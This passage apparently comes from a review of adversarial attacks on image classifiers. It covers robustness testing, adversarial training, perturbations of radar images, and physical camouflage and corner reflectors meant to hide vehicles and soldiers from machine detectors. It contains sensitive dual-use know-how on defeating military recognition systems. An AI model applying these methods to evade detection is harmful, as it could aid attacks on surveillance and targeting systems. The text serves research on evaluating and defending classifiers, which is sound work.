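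Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate such attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. The best tests therefore take a lot of work and are hard to compare. To deal with this problem in *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues generally don't rank networks with zero gradients, random elements or an internal optimisation loop, since these features often obstruct attacks without making the network more robust. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and they publish the lowest accuracy anybody has found.

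### Signs of a sound test

Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist from errors they had seen in published evaluations. Several of the checks need only a little extra computing.

| Check | What a sound test shows |
|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy falls no further |
| Restart from ten or more random points | Accuracy barely changes |
| Compare one large step with many small ones | Many small steps do more damage |
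| Raise the budget | Accuracy keeps falling, at least to the level of guessing |
| Try transferred attacks and attacks without gradients | They do less damage than the white-box attack |
| Add random noise of the same size | It does less damage than the attack |

A very large attack budget reveals a faulty robustness test because the correct result is known in advance. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to half the brightness range can turn any image into a uniform grey square, on which no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that nevertheless reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

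Transferred attacks help reveal when a classifier's gradients are hidden, because the attacker computes the perturbation on another model with usable gradients. But withstanding these attacks is weak evidence that a classifier is robust. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

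Testers should also combine the results of their attacks image by image, because two attacks that each change the classifier's label on 30 of 100 images may together change it on anywhere from 30 to 60.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every check, and note that some of the strongest defences had not been through all of them. Researchers have since come to use AutoAttack for much of the routine testing. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks, and uses it at several budgets on 1,024 images. A test of this kind has become a reasonable minimum, though an unusual defence still needs an attack designed for it.

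### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the defence that has best survived these tests. For each batch of training images, the developers run PGD against the network in its current state, and then adjust the weights so that the network names the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as two nested problems:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

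The inner maximisation finds the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then finds the weights θ that minimise the average loss under these perturbations.

The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with single-step attacks at a large budget, the networks learned to handle those perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

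In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computing as an ordinary one. They trained their best CIFAR-10 network on 300 million computer-generated images. From the trend across smaller networks, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing developers add. They link this limit to attacked images that no longer fit their labels.

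### How robust the best classifiers are

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks chosen for an experiment with human observers. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and every figure comes from the same 1,000 images. The last column is calculated from the clean and AutoAttack figures.

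| Network | Clean accuracy | After 100 PGD steps | After AutoAttack | AutoAttack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 41% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 24% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 22% |

AutoAttack lowers the PGD figures by only 1.6 to 4.3 points, so PGD with enough steps gives a fair estimate for networks of this kind. The gap is largest for the weakest network. Swin-L leads ConvNeXt-L by 22 images under AutoAttack, too few to be sure which is more robust. Even Swin-L loses more than a fifth of its correct answers to changes of at most 4 steps in 255.

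The next table gives RobustBench results as of April 2026 for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. "Best known" is the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced.

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
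| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse adds an operation to the leading network. It would rank first if AutoAttack were the only test, but an attack adapted to that operation put it second. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, another MeanSparse network lost first place in the same way. According to RobustBench, the CIFAR-100 leader has 75.22% clean accuracy but only 42.66% robust accuracy.

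The neural ODE network is a clearer example of overestimated robustness. Its designers built it on an existing network with a robust accuracy of 66.56%, and AutoAttack seemed to show an improvement of almost five points. Perturbations transferred from the original network then reduced the new network's accuracy to 64.20%, so the addition had not improved robustness.

### The price in clean accuracy

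The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training, but only 87.3% after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss across 186 robust models. On average, they were 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design on ImageNet, and 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget.

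The ImageNet figure is more reliable than the CIFAR-10 figure, because Bunzel had to use a related design as a stand-in for more than half of the CIFAR-10 models. Both figures are averages over models going back to 2018 or 2019, and newer models tend to lose less accuracy. However, some robust models were trained with millions of extra images that the ordinary networks lacked, which hides part of the loss of accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 model is just 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network in the RobustBench table, but it is also much larger and was trained on far more images.

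Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that all errors are equally costly and that a share *q* of incoming images carries a white-box perturbation within the budget. The ordinary network is right on 94.78% of the other images and on none of the attacked ones. The network of Mądry and colleagues overtakes it when

87.14(1 − *q*) + 44.04*q* > 94.78(1 − *q*)

which happens once *q* exceeds about 15%. For the current leader the threshold is about 1.5%. Against transferred attacks the ordinary network would keep some of its accuracy, so both thresholds would be higher.

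The calculation also leaves out weather. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of the images correctly, while the adversarially trained networks managed 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of degradation, including noise and blur, but a buyer who chose a classifier by its robust accuracy could get one that performs much worse in fog.

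## What a perturbation means in radar images

Researchers often test radar classifiers with a perturbation budget of 8/255, which lets each pixel change by up to 8 brightness levels. This budget comes from research on photographs. In radar images, however, an engineer chooses how to convert the recorded echoes to brightness levels. Depending on that choice, a change of 8 levels can represent a trivial or enormous change in an echo.

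### What a brightness level is worth

Each SAR pixel starts out as a complex number. Its magnitude shows how strong the echo was, and its phase shows where in its cycle the returning wave was. Echo power is proportional to the square of the magnitude. *SAR Image Scaling, Dynamic Range, Radiometric Calibration, and Display* (Doerry, 2019) reports that the strongest echoes in a scene can be more than ten billion times as powerful as the weakest. People can perceive a range of perhaps a thousand or ten thousand to one in a single image, and a typical screen accepts only 256 levels.

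One of Doerry's examples is an image of a test site in New Mexico, with magnitudes stored as counts from 0 to 65,535. The median is only 58 counts, because most of the image is bare ground. Doerry gives several formulas for converting a magnitude *p* into a display level *P*, including these two:

linear: *P* = 255*p* / (8 × 58)

logarithmic: *P* = 255 log₂(*p*) / 16

When an attacker adds 8 levels to a pixel, the change always corresponds to about 15 counts under the linear formula. Under the logarithmic formula, it always multiplies the magnitude by 1.42, which doubles the echo power. The table shows the resulting changes in echo power.

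| Pixel | Magnitude before | Echo power, linear | Echo power, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar shadow | 13 counts | × 4.5 | × 2 |
| Ordinary ground | 58 counts | × 1.6 | × 2 |
| Bright reflection | 400 counts | × 1.07 | × 2 |

An attacker can greatly brighten the shadows in the linear image but can hardly strengthen the reflections from a vehicle. In the logarithmic image, the attacker can double or halve any echo. The linear formula also turns everything above 464 counts white, so if a metal corner measured 10,000 counts, its echo power would have to fall about 500-fold before its pixel became 8 levels darker.

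Dividing every magnitude by the brightest one in the image has more extreme consequences. In Doerry's example, 8/255 of the full range is about 2,056 counts, or 35 times the median, so the attacker could hide the ground under a pattern of their own. Hardly anybody would notice the pattern on a screen with the same scaling, because the ground would look almost black with or without it. An analyst who brightened the image to inspect the ground would probably see the pattern immediately.

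### Speckle and phase

Speckle, the grain in SAR images, also makes small changes hard to see. Doerry and Bickel (2024) explain in *Notes on Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Quality* that the speckled magnitudes over even ground follow a Rayleigh distribution. If the median is 58 counts, a tenth of the pixels will be below 23 counts and another tenth above 106. The echo power at 106 counts is about 22 times that at 23, so doubling the power of a single pixel stays well within the natural variation.

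A perturbation hidden by speckle is still more harmful to a classifier than the speckle itself, because the attacker chooses changes whose effects add up. How well speckle hides a perturbation depends on how the image is processed. Radar operators can average several images of a scene to smooth out the speckle, and a perturbation added afterwards would be easier to see.

Displays normally discard phase, but a classifier may use it. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) points out that radar classifiers may work on greyscale images or on the complex data, and in the second case an attacker can change the phase alone. *Perturbing the Phase* (2026) describes such attacks on networks for polarimetric radar, which records echoes in more than one polarisation. Iterative phase attacks reduced the networks' scores to 0 on every task at perturbation sizes of 0.01 and above. Attacks that could change both phase and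 magnitude never did so at any size tested. Being able to change magnitude as well should not weaken an attack, so either the unrestricted attacks failed to find the strongest perturbations or 0.01 represents a larger change when it applies only to phase.

An attack that changes only the phase of a radar image would leave its ordinary magnitude display unchanged. If experimenters showed people that display and gave a network the complex-valued data, the people would lose no accuracy, but only because they had not seen the attack.

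### Accuracy under projected gradient descent

Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, set out to make robust radar classifiers small and fast enough for hardware such as satellites. They adversarially trained three networks and then attacked them with 20 steps of PGD, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 for both the training and the attack. Their images showed the MSTAR vehicles and five classes of ship from another radar dataset, FUSAR-Ship. The table gives the accuracy of the full-sized networks.

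| Network | Vehicles, clean | Vehicles, after PGD | Ships, clean | Ships, after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% | 54.5% | 42.4% |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% | 45.0% | 39.0% |
| Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% | 52.1% | 41.8% |

On vehicles, Attn-CNN is the most accurate network without an attack, but Two-Stream is eight points more accurate than Attn-CNN under attack. The attack overturned a similar share of correct answers on the vehicle and ship sets, between about 12% and 22%. The ship results look much worse because the ship networks were already weak before the attack. They had trained on only 500 images, and the classes were very uneven in size.

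Compressing AlexNet to about an eighteenth of its original size lowered its accuracy on attacked vehicles only from 75.4% to 73.1%. All these figures are upper limits, because the team started the attack from the original image, without random restarts, and did not use AutoAttack.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues chose 8/255 because it is common in robustness research and because they think it balances a strong test against changes too small for people to notice. They describe their radar images as intensity maps with values normalised to between 0 and 1. On that description, the scale could be linear or logarithmic, and the maximum could be set for each image or for the whole dataset. The 83.8% therefore can't show how much an echo may change before the network fails.

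### Defending a classifier with generated views

In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller perturbation budget was enough to defeat the undefended classifier. The paper's defence uses a second network to generate pictures of the same vehicle from other radar angles, starting from the possibly attacked image. The classifier labels each generated picture, and the majority label is used. The new views are meant to preserve the vehicle but not the perturbation.

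| PGD budget | Undefended | Vote over ten generated views |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.0% | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 44.0% | 95.5% |
| 0.002 | 7.1% | 94.2% |
| 0.005 | 0.0% | 94.2% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest of these budgets is 1.3 brightness levels out of 255. The smallest is a quarter of a level, and saving the attacked image in ordinary 8-bit format would erase it. The classifier was also very sensitive to random noise. When the team added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to unattacked images and took a vote over 100 noisy copies, accuracy was only 29%.

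The scaling may explain this fragility. If Doerry's example image were divided by its brightest pixel, typical ground would have a value of about 0.0009, and noise of 0.01 would be about 11 times as large. A budget far below 8/255 may therefore still be large compared with most pixel values in the image.

The defended classifier's 94% accuracy shows resistance only to an attacker who does not know about the defence. The attacker in this experiment targeted the original classifier and ignored the generated views. Accuracy also hardly changes as the perturbation budget grows, which usually means that an attack is not testing the defence effectively. Brignac and colleagues leave attacks on the complete system to future work.

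The undefended column also seems to use a different measure. Brignac and colleagues describe a test set of 500 images, but their defended percentages fit counts out of 550, and their undefended percentages under attack fit counts out of 495. Since 495 is 90% of 550, the undefended figures probably omit the images that the classifier mislabelled before the attack. Including those images would lower the 44.0% to 39.6%. This correction makes the defence look slightly better, but it is small next to the gap between the two columns.

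The tests also included attacks that imitate extra reflecting points on or near the vehicle. The defence did somewhat worse against one of these. When the attacker added three points, accuracy was 85.6% with the defence and 30.5% without it.

### Warping the image

An attack can also move parts of the image instead of changing their brightness. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) slightly stretches and shifts parts of a radar image. It allows larger shifts in the background than in the centre, where the vehicle is, because classifiers trained on MSTAR rely partly on the ground. On eight ordinary networks, this white-box attack overturned an average of 78.62% of correct answers, compared with 72.95% for PGD, also a white-box attack.

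They then tested three defences on one of the networks, a ResNet. The table gives attack success rates, so lower numbers mean a better defence.

| Defence | PGD | Warping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 81.7% |
| Adversarial training | 48.3% | 63.0% |
| Vote over noisy copies | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| JPEG compression | 46.2% | 78.6% |

JPEG compression discards fine detail, which removes part of a pixel-by-pixel perturbation but leaves a smooth warp almost intact. Adversarial training helped most against warping, although the network was trained on PGD images, not warped ones. The study does not report the defended network's clean accuracy, so these success rates can't be converted into robust accuracy.

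The comparison with PGD may understate PGD's strength. PGD takes many small steps, which should do more damage than a single large one, yet a one-step attack beat it on three of the eight networks. The networks also kept more than a quarter of their correct answers under PGD, whereas none remained in Brignac and colleagues' test at 0.005. Zhang, Qin and colleagues do not state the PGD budget, but their image-quality scores imply a typical change of about 7 levels out of 255, or 0.027. The two studies differ in networks and scaling, so this is not proof, but a better-tuned PGD might well have matched or beaten the warping attack.

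### Changing the file or changing the scene

All the attacks described so far alter an image after the radar has produced it. An attacker would need access to the computer system between the step that forms the image and the classifier. With that access, the attacker could perhaps replace the whole image or change the classifier's answer. Keeping the perturbation small makes sense mainly if a person or another program will check the image.

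To change the scene, an attacker only needs access to the vehicle or the ground around it, which an army normally has for its own tanks. The attacker doesn't have to break into the opponent's computers, but still has to know the classifier or have a good substitute to work out which changes will fool it. An attacker could also transmit false echoes to the radar. Zhang, Qin and colleagues mention this as a possible way to reproduce their warps in practice, which they expect to be difficult.

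*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) argued that limits on individual pixels are less relevant to radar imaging, and modelled the perturbation as added reflecting points instead. The result may still be impossible to build. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) object in *SAIPAS* that the method can place reflecting points in a radar shadow, which the pulse never reaches.

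Lemeire and colleagues simulated metal corner reflectors, which send a strong echo back towards the radar, on and around the vehicles in MSTAR. The attack is limited by the number and size of the reflectors. Lemeire and colleagues looked for arrangements that work from all sides, whereas earlier studies had assumed that the attacker knows the radar's direction. The classifier they attacked was 99.6% accurate on unaltered images.

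| Reflectors | Radar's viewing direction | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4, placed at random | Unknown | 7.4% |
| 3, optimised | Unknown | 40.7% |
| 4, optimised | Unknown | 69.1% |
| 8, optimised | Unknown | 82.2% |
| 1, optimised | Known to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 1, optimised | Known exactly | up to 99.2% |

The random arrangement is a useful control because it shows that a few bright spots alone do not cause misclassification. The 99.2% figure is the least informative because the experimenters tested each arrangement on the same image they had used to optimise it.

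The experiment took place entirely in software. MSTAR stores brightness on an arbitrary scale, so the team had to guess how bright a reflector would appear. They set its head-on brightness to half the average peak brightness of the vehicles. The simulation ignores echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull, and it ignores the possibility that the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. The attacker must also know the radar's technical specifications, place every reflector precisely, and realign them if the vehicle moves. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody had yet demonstrated such an attack with a real radar in flight. The 69.1% is therefore best read as evidence of a weakness in the classifier, not as a forecast of how often reflectors would protect a tank.

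### What "imperceptible" means for a radar image

Researchers disagree about whether these attacks are visible and whether visibility matters. Wickramasinghe and colleagues write that perturbations of radar images can be imperceptible to people. Zhang, Qin and colleagues say that effective attacks on radar images often need visible distortion, and they designed the warping attack to reduce this distortion. Lemeire and colleagues consider subtlety less important, since people find radar images hard to read.

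Only Zhang, Qin and colleagues put numbers on visibility. They used three standard measures of how closely an altered picture resembles the original.

| Measure | What it compares | PGD | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is closer) | Pixel values | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| SSIM (1 is identical) | Local brightness, contrast and structure | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS (0 is identical) | Internal responses of a neural network | 0.34 | 0.29 |

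The warped images are closer to the originals than the PGD images are on two measures, but further away on PSNR. Their PSNR of 30.1 corresponds to a typical change of 8 brightness levels, compared with 7 for PGD. An SSIM of 0.57 would usually mean obvious damage in a photograph.

Researchers developed SSIM and LPIPS to match people's judgements of ordinary pictures, and speckle can make such measures unreliable. Two radar images of the same tank from slightly different angles have different speckle, so they could get a poor similarity score even if an analyst saw the same tank in both. Conversely, turning one black pixel white in a 128 by 128 image gives a PSNR of 42, better than any attack in the study, but an analyst might notice the new bright point at once.

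An analyst who notices an unexpected bright point in a radar image may not suspect an attack, because radar images contain many misleading features that nobody put there. Doerry and Bickel show a tank that appears to have three gun barrels, two of them produced by echoes that bounced off the ground. An analyst used to such effects might see an extra reflection, ignore it and still name the vehicle correctly. Another might see no difference between two images and be unable to name the vehicle in either. Measuring the similarity between the images would not show which analyst could name the vehicle.

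None of the four recent studies, *ARMOR*, *SRAW-Attack*, *SAIPAS* and the one on generated views, tested human observers. They also do not report how many of the unaltered vehicles a radar analyst could name, so there is no baseline for measuring how much an attack reduces human accuracy. Ewing and colleagues showed in 2007 that researchers can test working analysts on radar images under realistic conditions, six years before the first paper on adversarial perturbations of neural networks.

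## Physical patterns and camouflage

An army can confuse an opponent's radar with metal reflectors. To counter visible and thermal cameras, it can change the paint, clothing or coverings of its own vehicles and soldiers. A physical attack is a change of this kind computed to make a machine recogniser miss or misidentify the target. Because the change is part of the scene, every camera that films the target may record it, and people can usually see it too.

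Ordinary camouflage also alters the target's surface, but it is designed to deceive people. *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds used at sea. Concealment blends the ship into its background, while disruptive camouflage makes its type, size, course or speed hard to judge. The dazzle paint of the world wars was disruptive and did not necessarily make a ship harder to see. Similarly, a pattern aimed at a machine can cause it to misclassify a target that remains plainly visible.

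In a digital perturbation, the attacker sets the exact value of every pixel in the recorded image. With paint, the attacker can use much stronger contrasts than a budget of 8/255 allows, but only on the target itself, and cannot control how the camera records the paint.

### Surviving range, angle and light

A pattern computed for one photograph may fail in another. It appears smaller as the target moves away. At 6.8 kilometres, a vehicle 2.3 metres high is about 7 pixels tall in images from the border camera that Perić and colleagues measured. Each pixel covers some 33 centimetres of the vehicle, so finer detail in the pattern is lost. When the vehicle turns, part of the pattern is hidden and the rest appears at a slant. Shade, mud and the camera's processing change the colours.

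The pattern may also have no effect on a different sensor. Two paints of different colours look the same in a long-wave thermal image if their temperature and emissivity are equal, so a thermal pattern needs materials that differ in temperature or emissivity. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, mentions earlier work on clothing that used aerogel, an insulating material, to form a pattern like a QR code.

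Attackers deal with changing conditions by computing the pattern for many of them at once:

min over *P* of the average over *c* of *S*(*R*(*P*, *c*))

Here *P* is the pattern and *c* is one combination of range, angle and lighting. *R* is the image a camera would record of the target under those conditions, and *S* measures how well the detector finds the target. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *VFACamou* to design clothing that hides people from drones. They rendered a virtual person from random directions, at four sizes and in lighting matched to the background. In simulation, the detector Faster R-CNN missed the person 93% of the time. When the pattern was trained without varied sizes, the detector missed the person 59% of the time.

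To measure whether a physical pattern still works when viewing conditions change, testers have to film the target at several ranges, from all sides, in different light and with each relevant sensor, and report the results for each condition separately. They also need a control, such as the same colours in a random arrangement, because a detector may struggle with any unusual paint.

### One overlay on thermal video

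In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch institute TNO tested how well a single pattern worked across objects of different scales and types. They attacked digitally, adding one faint pattern with a budget of 8/255 to every frame of stored video. They computed the pattern using the weights of the target detector, a YOLOv3 they had trained on the US Army's ATR image database. The method resembles PGD, except that it aims to make the detector find nothing.

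They computed one pattern from daytime thermal video of vehicles at 1,500 metres and applied it at seven other distances.

| Distance | mAP without pattern | mAP with pattern | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 86% | 9% | 90% |
| 2,000 m | 81% | 5% | 94% |
| 2,500 m | 69% | 15% | 78% |
| 3,000 m | 48% | 8% | 84% |
| 3,500 m | 50% | 8% | 84% |
| 4,000 m | 40% | 1% | 99% |
| 4,500 m | 10% | 0% | 100% |

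The average reduction was 89%. The median of these seven figures is 90%, although the abstract gives it as above 95%. The 100% reduction at the longest range means little, because the detector found hardly anything there before the attack. Random noise of the same strength reduced mAP by only 1%, and a shuffled copy of the pattern reduced it by 16%, so most of the effect came from the arrangement of the pixels.

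A pattern computed from a BMP-2 and an SUV also worked on other vehicles, reducing mAP by 94% to 100% for each of seven other types. The vehicles drove in circles, so the frames include every viewing angle and many positions in the image, but van Lier and colleagues do not report scores by angle or position. The average reduction could therefore be high even if the pattern failed whenever a tank faced the camera.

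Switching to another sensor or time of day weakened the attack much more. The table gives the average reduction in mAP.

| Pattern computed from | Thermal, day | Thermal, night | Visible, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Thermal, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible, day | 7% | 2% | 75% |

Each kind of video had its own detector, so these drops reflect a change of network as well as a change of image.

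The good results across distances do not apply to paint, because the overlay has the same fine detail in every frame and also covers the ground around the vehicle, whereas a painted pattern shrinks with the tank as distance increases. Van Lier and colleagues chose 8/255 partly by inspecting the altered frames, and judged the pattern more visible from 9/255 upwards. They think trained operators might notice what untrained people miss, but they report no test with either group.

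### Early patterns for ships and vehicles

In 2020, Løkken and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment imitated paint more closely, though also in software. They marked an area on the ship in 500 photographs of frigates and trained a network to fill it with a pattern that would make a classifier label the frigate as civilian. They blurred the edges of the area and made the pattern slightly transparent so that it would look painted on. When they filled the area with a checkerboard or a piece of a cruise ship as controls, every classifier still recognised the frigates as military.

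One pattern, computed against a classifier of frigates and cruise ships, fooled that classifier on five of six test photographs but fooled none of the three classifiers trained on a wider range of ships. Another pattern, computed against four classifiers at once, made each of them label at least two of the six frigates as civilian, but the team tested it only on those four. The team had earlier found that its patterns withstood noise better than a loss of contrast or resolution. This sensitivity is a serious weakness at sea, where haze and distance reduce both.

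The US Army Engineer Research and Development Center later tried real objects. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, Yu and Chopra altered 1/35-scale plastic models of the Bradley fighting vehicle and the M1064 mortar carrier and photographed them with a smartphone. Models have the advantage over software of being lit by real light. But a model this small, photographed from one metre, appears the same size as a real vehicle 35 metres away. The camera would have to be nearly 29 metres from the model to imitate a distance of one kilometre, and even then there would be no haze or engine heat.

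It was also doubtful whether anyone could use such attacks in war. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND (2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects. They judged many of them infeasible because the attacker would have to know too much about the system and would lack a practical way to carry them out.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

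Some recent teams still use scale models. For *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), researchers printed patterns on 1:24 models of an Audi and photographed them from several angles and distances. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% with a 1:18 model, depending on which group of networks was attacked. These rates were lower than in simulation, mainly because the virtual scenes did not match the real ones.

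The 100% success rate in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers projected images of camouflaged vehicles onto 3D-printed scenes and had too few photographs to calculate a reliable average precision. The detector still gave some of the vehicles confidence scores of up to about 0.71, and these counted as hidden only because the detection threshold was set at 0.806.

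Yan and colleagues tested their pattern at full size. They printed it on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers, filmed one wearer from a drone and counted the frames in which each of five detectors missed the wearer. Success per frame can differ greatly from success over time. If a detector running at 30 frames a second misses someone in 90% of frames, the chance of going undetected for a full second is about 4% when the misses are independent, but could be close to 90% when they are consecutive. The design process also covered only views from 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, which leaves out a drone passing overhead.

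The Fraunhofer study is purely a simulation, but it has better controls. Its patterns start from 256 scattered points, each with a colour from a fixed camouflage palette. Every pixel takes the colour of the nearest point, which produces angular patches like those of military "splinter" camouflage. To make the pattern respond smoothly when a point moves, so that gradients are usable, the calculation mixes the colours with these weights:

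weight of point *i* = exp(−*d*ᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ₖ/τ)

Here *d*ᵢ is the distance from the pixel to point *i*, and τ is 0.001 on a pattern one unit wide. A point that is half a pixel closer than another supplies about 88% of the colour, so the patches keep fairly sharp edges. The attack moves the points but doesn't change the palette. The control is a random pattern in the same colours. The table gives the range of average precision over five palettes.

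| Where the pattern appears | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted onto people in photographs | 45% | 39–42% |
| All the clothing of computer-generated people | 59–70% | 26–29% |
| The same people on new backgrounds | 86–89% | 38–51% |

The researchers computed the clothing patterns against a single YOLO model, but the patterns reduced the average precision of a range of YOLO models by 37 points on average. This weakens RAND's objection that attackers need detailed knowledge of the system, but only slightly, because the models are closely related and were trained on the same photographs.

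Colour mattered as much as shape. Repainting a pattern in another palette removed nearly all of its effect, and brightening one dark green almost to lime raised average precision by about 17 points. Faded or muddy cloth might therefore protect its wearer less. The test images show people large and near the centre, so the results give little evidence of how well the patterns would work on a distant soldier.

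### Camouflage tested on people and a detector

Yan and colleagues write in their abstract that their clothing reduces detection by people, but they did not test this with human observers. Their only result on appearance is a colour-similarity score, which rose from 64% to 75% when they took camouflage colours and texture into account in the design.

In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues at TNO (2025) asked whether a detector could replace the human observers who usually judge ordinary camouflage. They pasted a picture of one man into a dune landscape and an Amsterdam street, at eight positions in each. He wore one of four suits, with colours taken from one scene or the other and either averaged into a single colour or arranged in a fractal pattern, with irregular patches at every scale. This gave 64 images.

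Six people without military experience, including two who co-wrote the study, saw each image four times. They pressed a key as soon as they found the man, then clicked on his position. The experimenters also measured his conspicuity. Observers looked far to one side of him and moved their gaze closer until they could identify a person out of the corner of their eye. The farther away their gaze was at that point, the more conspicuous he was. For the machine comparison, the experimenters used the confidence of YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector.

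Another test used 14 frames from a film of a soldier walking through a forest. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the images in the same order and −1 when they put them in opposite orders.

| Measures compared | 64 pasted images | 14 film frames |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO confidence and search time | −0.65 | −0.30 |
| YOLO confidence and conspicuity | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Search time and conspicuity | −0.84 | −0.05 |

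The figures −0.30 and −0.05 are not statistically significant. Observers found the soldier within 0.75 seconds on average in every frame of the film, which left little variation to explain.

The correlations for the pasted images are high, probably in part because the man was smaller at some positions than at others, and small figures are harder for both people and detectors to find. A high correlation across all the images therefore does not prove that YOLO would rank the suits as people do. The experiment measured speed more than accuracy, because observers clicked in the wrong place on only four of 1,536 trials.

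The fractal suit in dune colours affected people and YOLO differently. YOLO had trouble detecting it in both scenes, and in the street YOLO's confidence was lower when the man was near than when he was far away. People found dune-coloured suits in the street slightly faster (0.86 seconds) than street-coloured ones (0.94 seconds). Van der Burg and colleagues think the high-contrast patches broke up the man's arms and legs at close range and blurred together farther away. YOLO seems to need most of a body to detect a person, while people can recognise one from parts of the body. YOLO also missed the soldier in the film when he squatted. Nobody had computed the fractal pattern to defeat YOLO, but at close range it had much the same effect as an adversarial pattern.

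### Patterns that draw the eye

A high-contrast pattern may hide a soldier from a detector but make him easier for a person to spot. In a hypothetical example, the pattern cuts the detector's recall from 80% to 20% but raises the recall of a person searching the same images from 50% to 80%. Whether the pattern helps the soldier depends on how the opponent divides the search between detectors and people.

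| Who searches | Found in ordinary uniform | Found in patterned uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 80% | 20% |
| Person alone | 50% | 80% |
| Both, if their misses are unrelated | 90% | 84% |
| Person who checks only the detector's alerts | at most 80% | at most 20% |

An adversarial pattern that is conspicuous to people still protects a soldier very effectively if they look only where the detector has raised an alert, because the pattern prevents the alert. It gives the soldier almost no protection if people also search for themselves.

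Adversarial patterns might attract less human attention if they looked like ordinary camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* concludes that people cannot distinguish its optimised patterns from ordinary ones of the same type, but it includes no observer test and leaves human factors to future studies. Even if observers cannot tell two splinter patterns apart, they may still spot both wearers immediately.

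Software can also look for adversarial patterns directly. *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* describes an experiment at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies. Van Etten pasted ten published adversarial patches onto satellite images and trained a detector to find them. On 1,029 test images it reached an F1 score of 0.999. F1 combines precision and recall, so the detector missed almost no patches and raised almost no false alarms. Van Etten questions whether something so easy to find deserves to be called camouflage. But the detector had trained on the same ten patches, and a new patch, or one that resembles ordinary camouflage, could be much harder to find. The score also does not measure whether a person would notice the patches.

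A test that captures both effects has to show people and detectors the same target in the same places, with three finishes: ordinary camouflage, the optimised pattern, and the optimised pattern's colours in a random arrangement. Some scenes should contain no target. Testers need to record hits and false alarms for both people and detectors, with the detector's threshold fixed, and search times for people. Observers must not know whether a target is present and must see each place only once. Testers should also record anything that looked odd to an observer, because someone who reports a strange patch by the treeline has found the soldier's position without recognising a soldier.

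## Whether images made to fool machines also fool people

Projected gradient descent requires the weights of the system it attacks, which experimenters cannot read from a person's brain. They therefore show people images altered to fool a machine. This is a transferred attack, whereas the machine usually faces a white-box attack, which is computed from its own weights.

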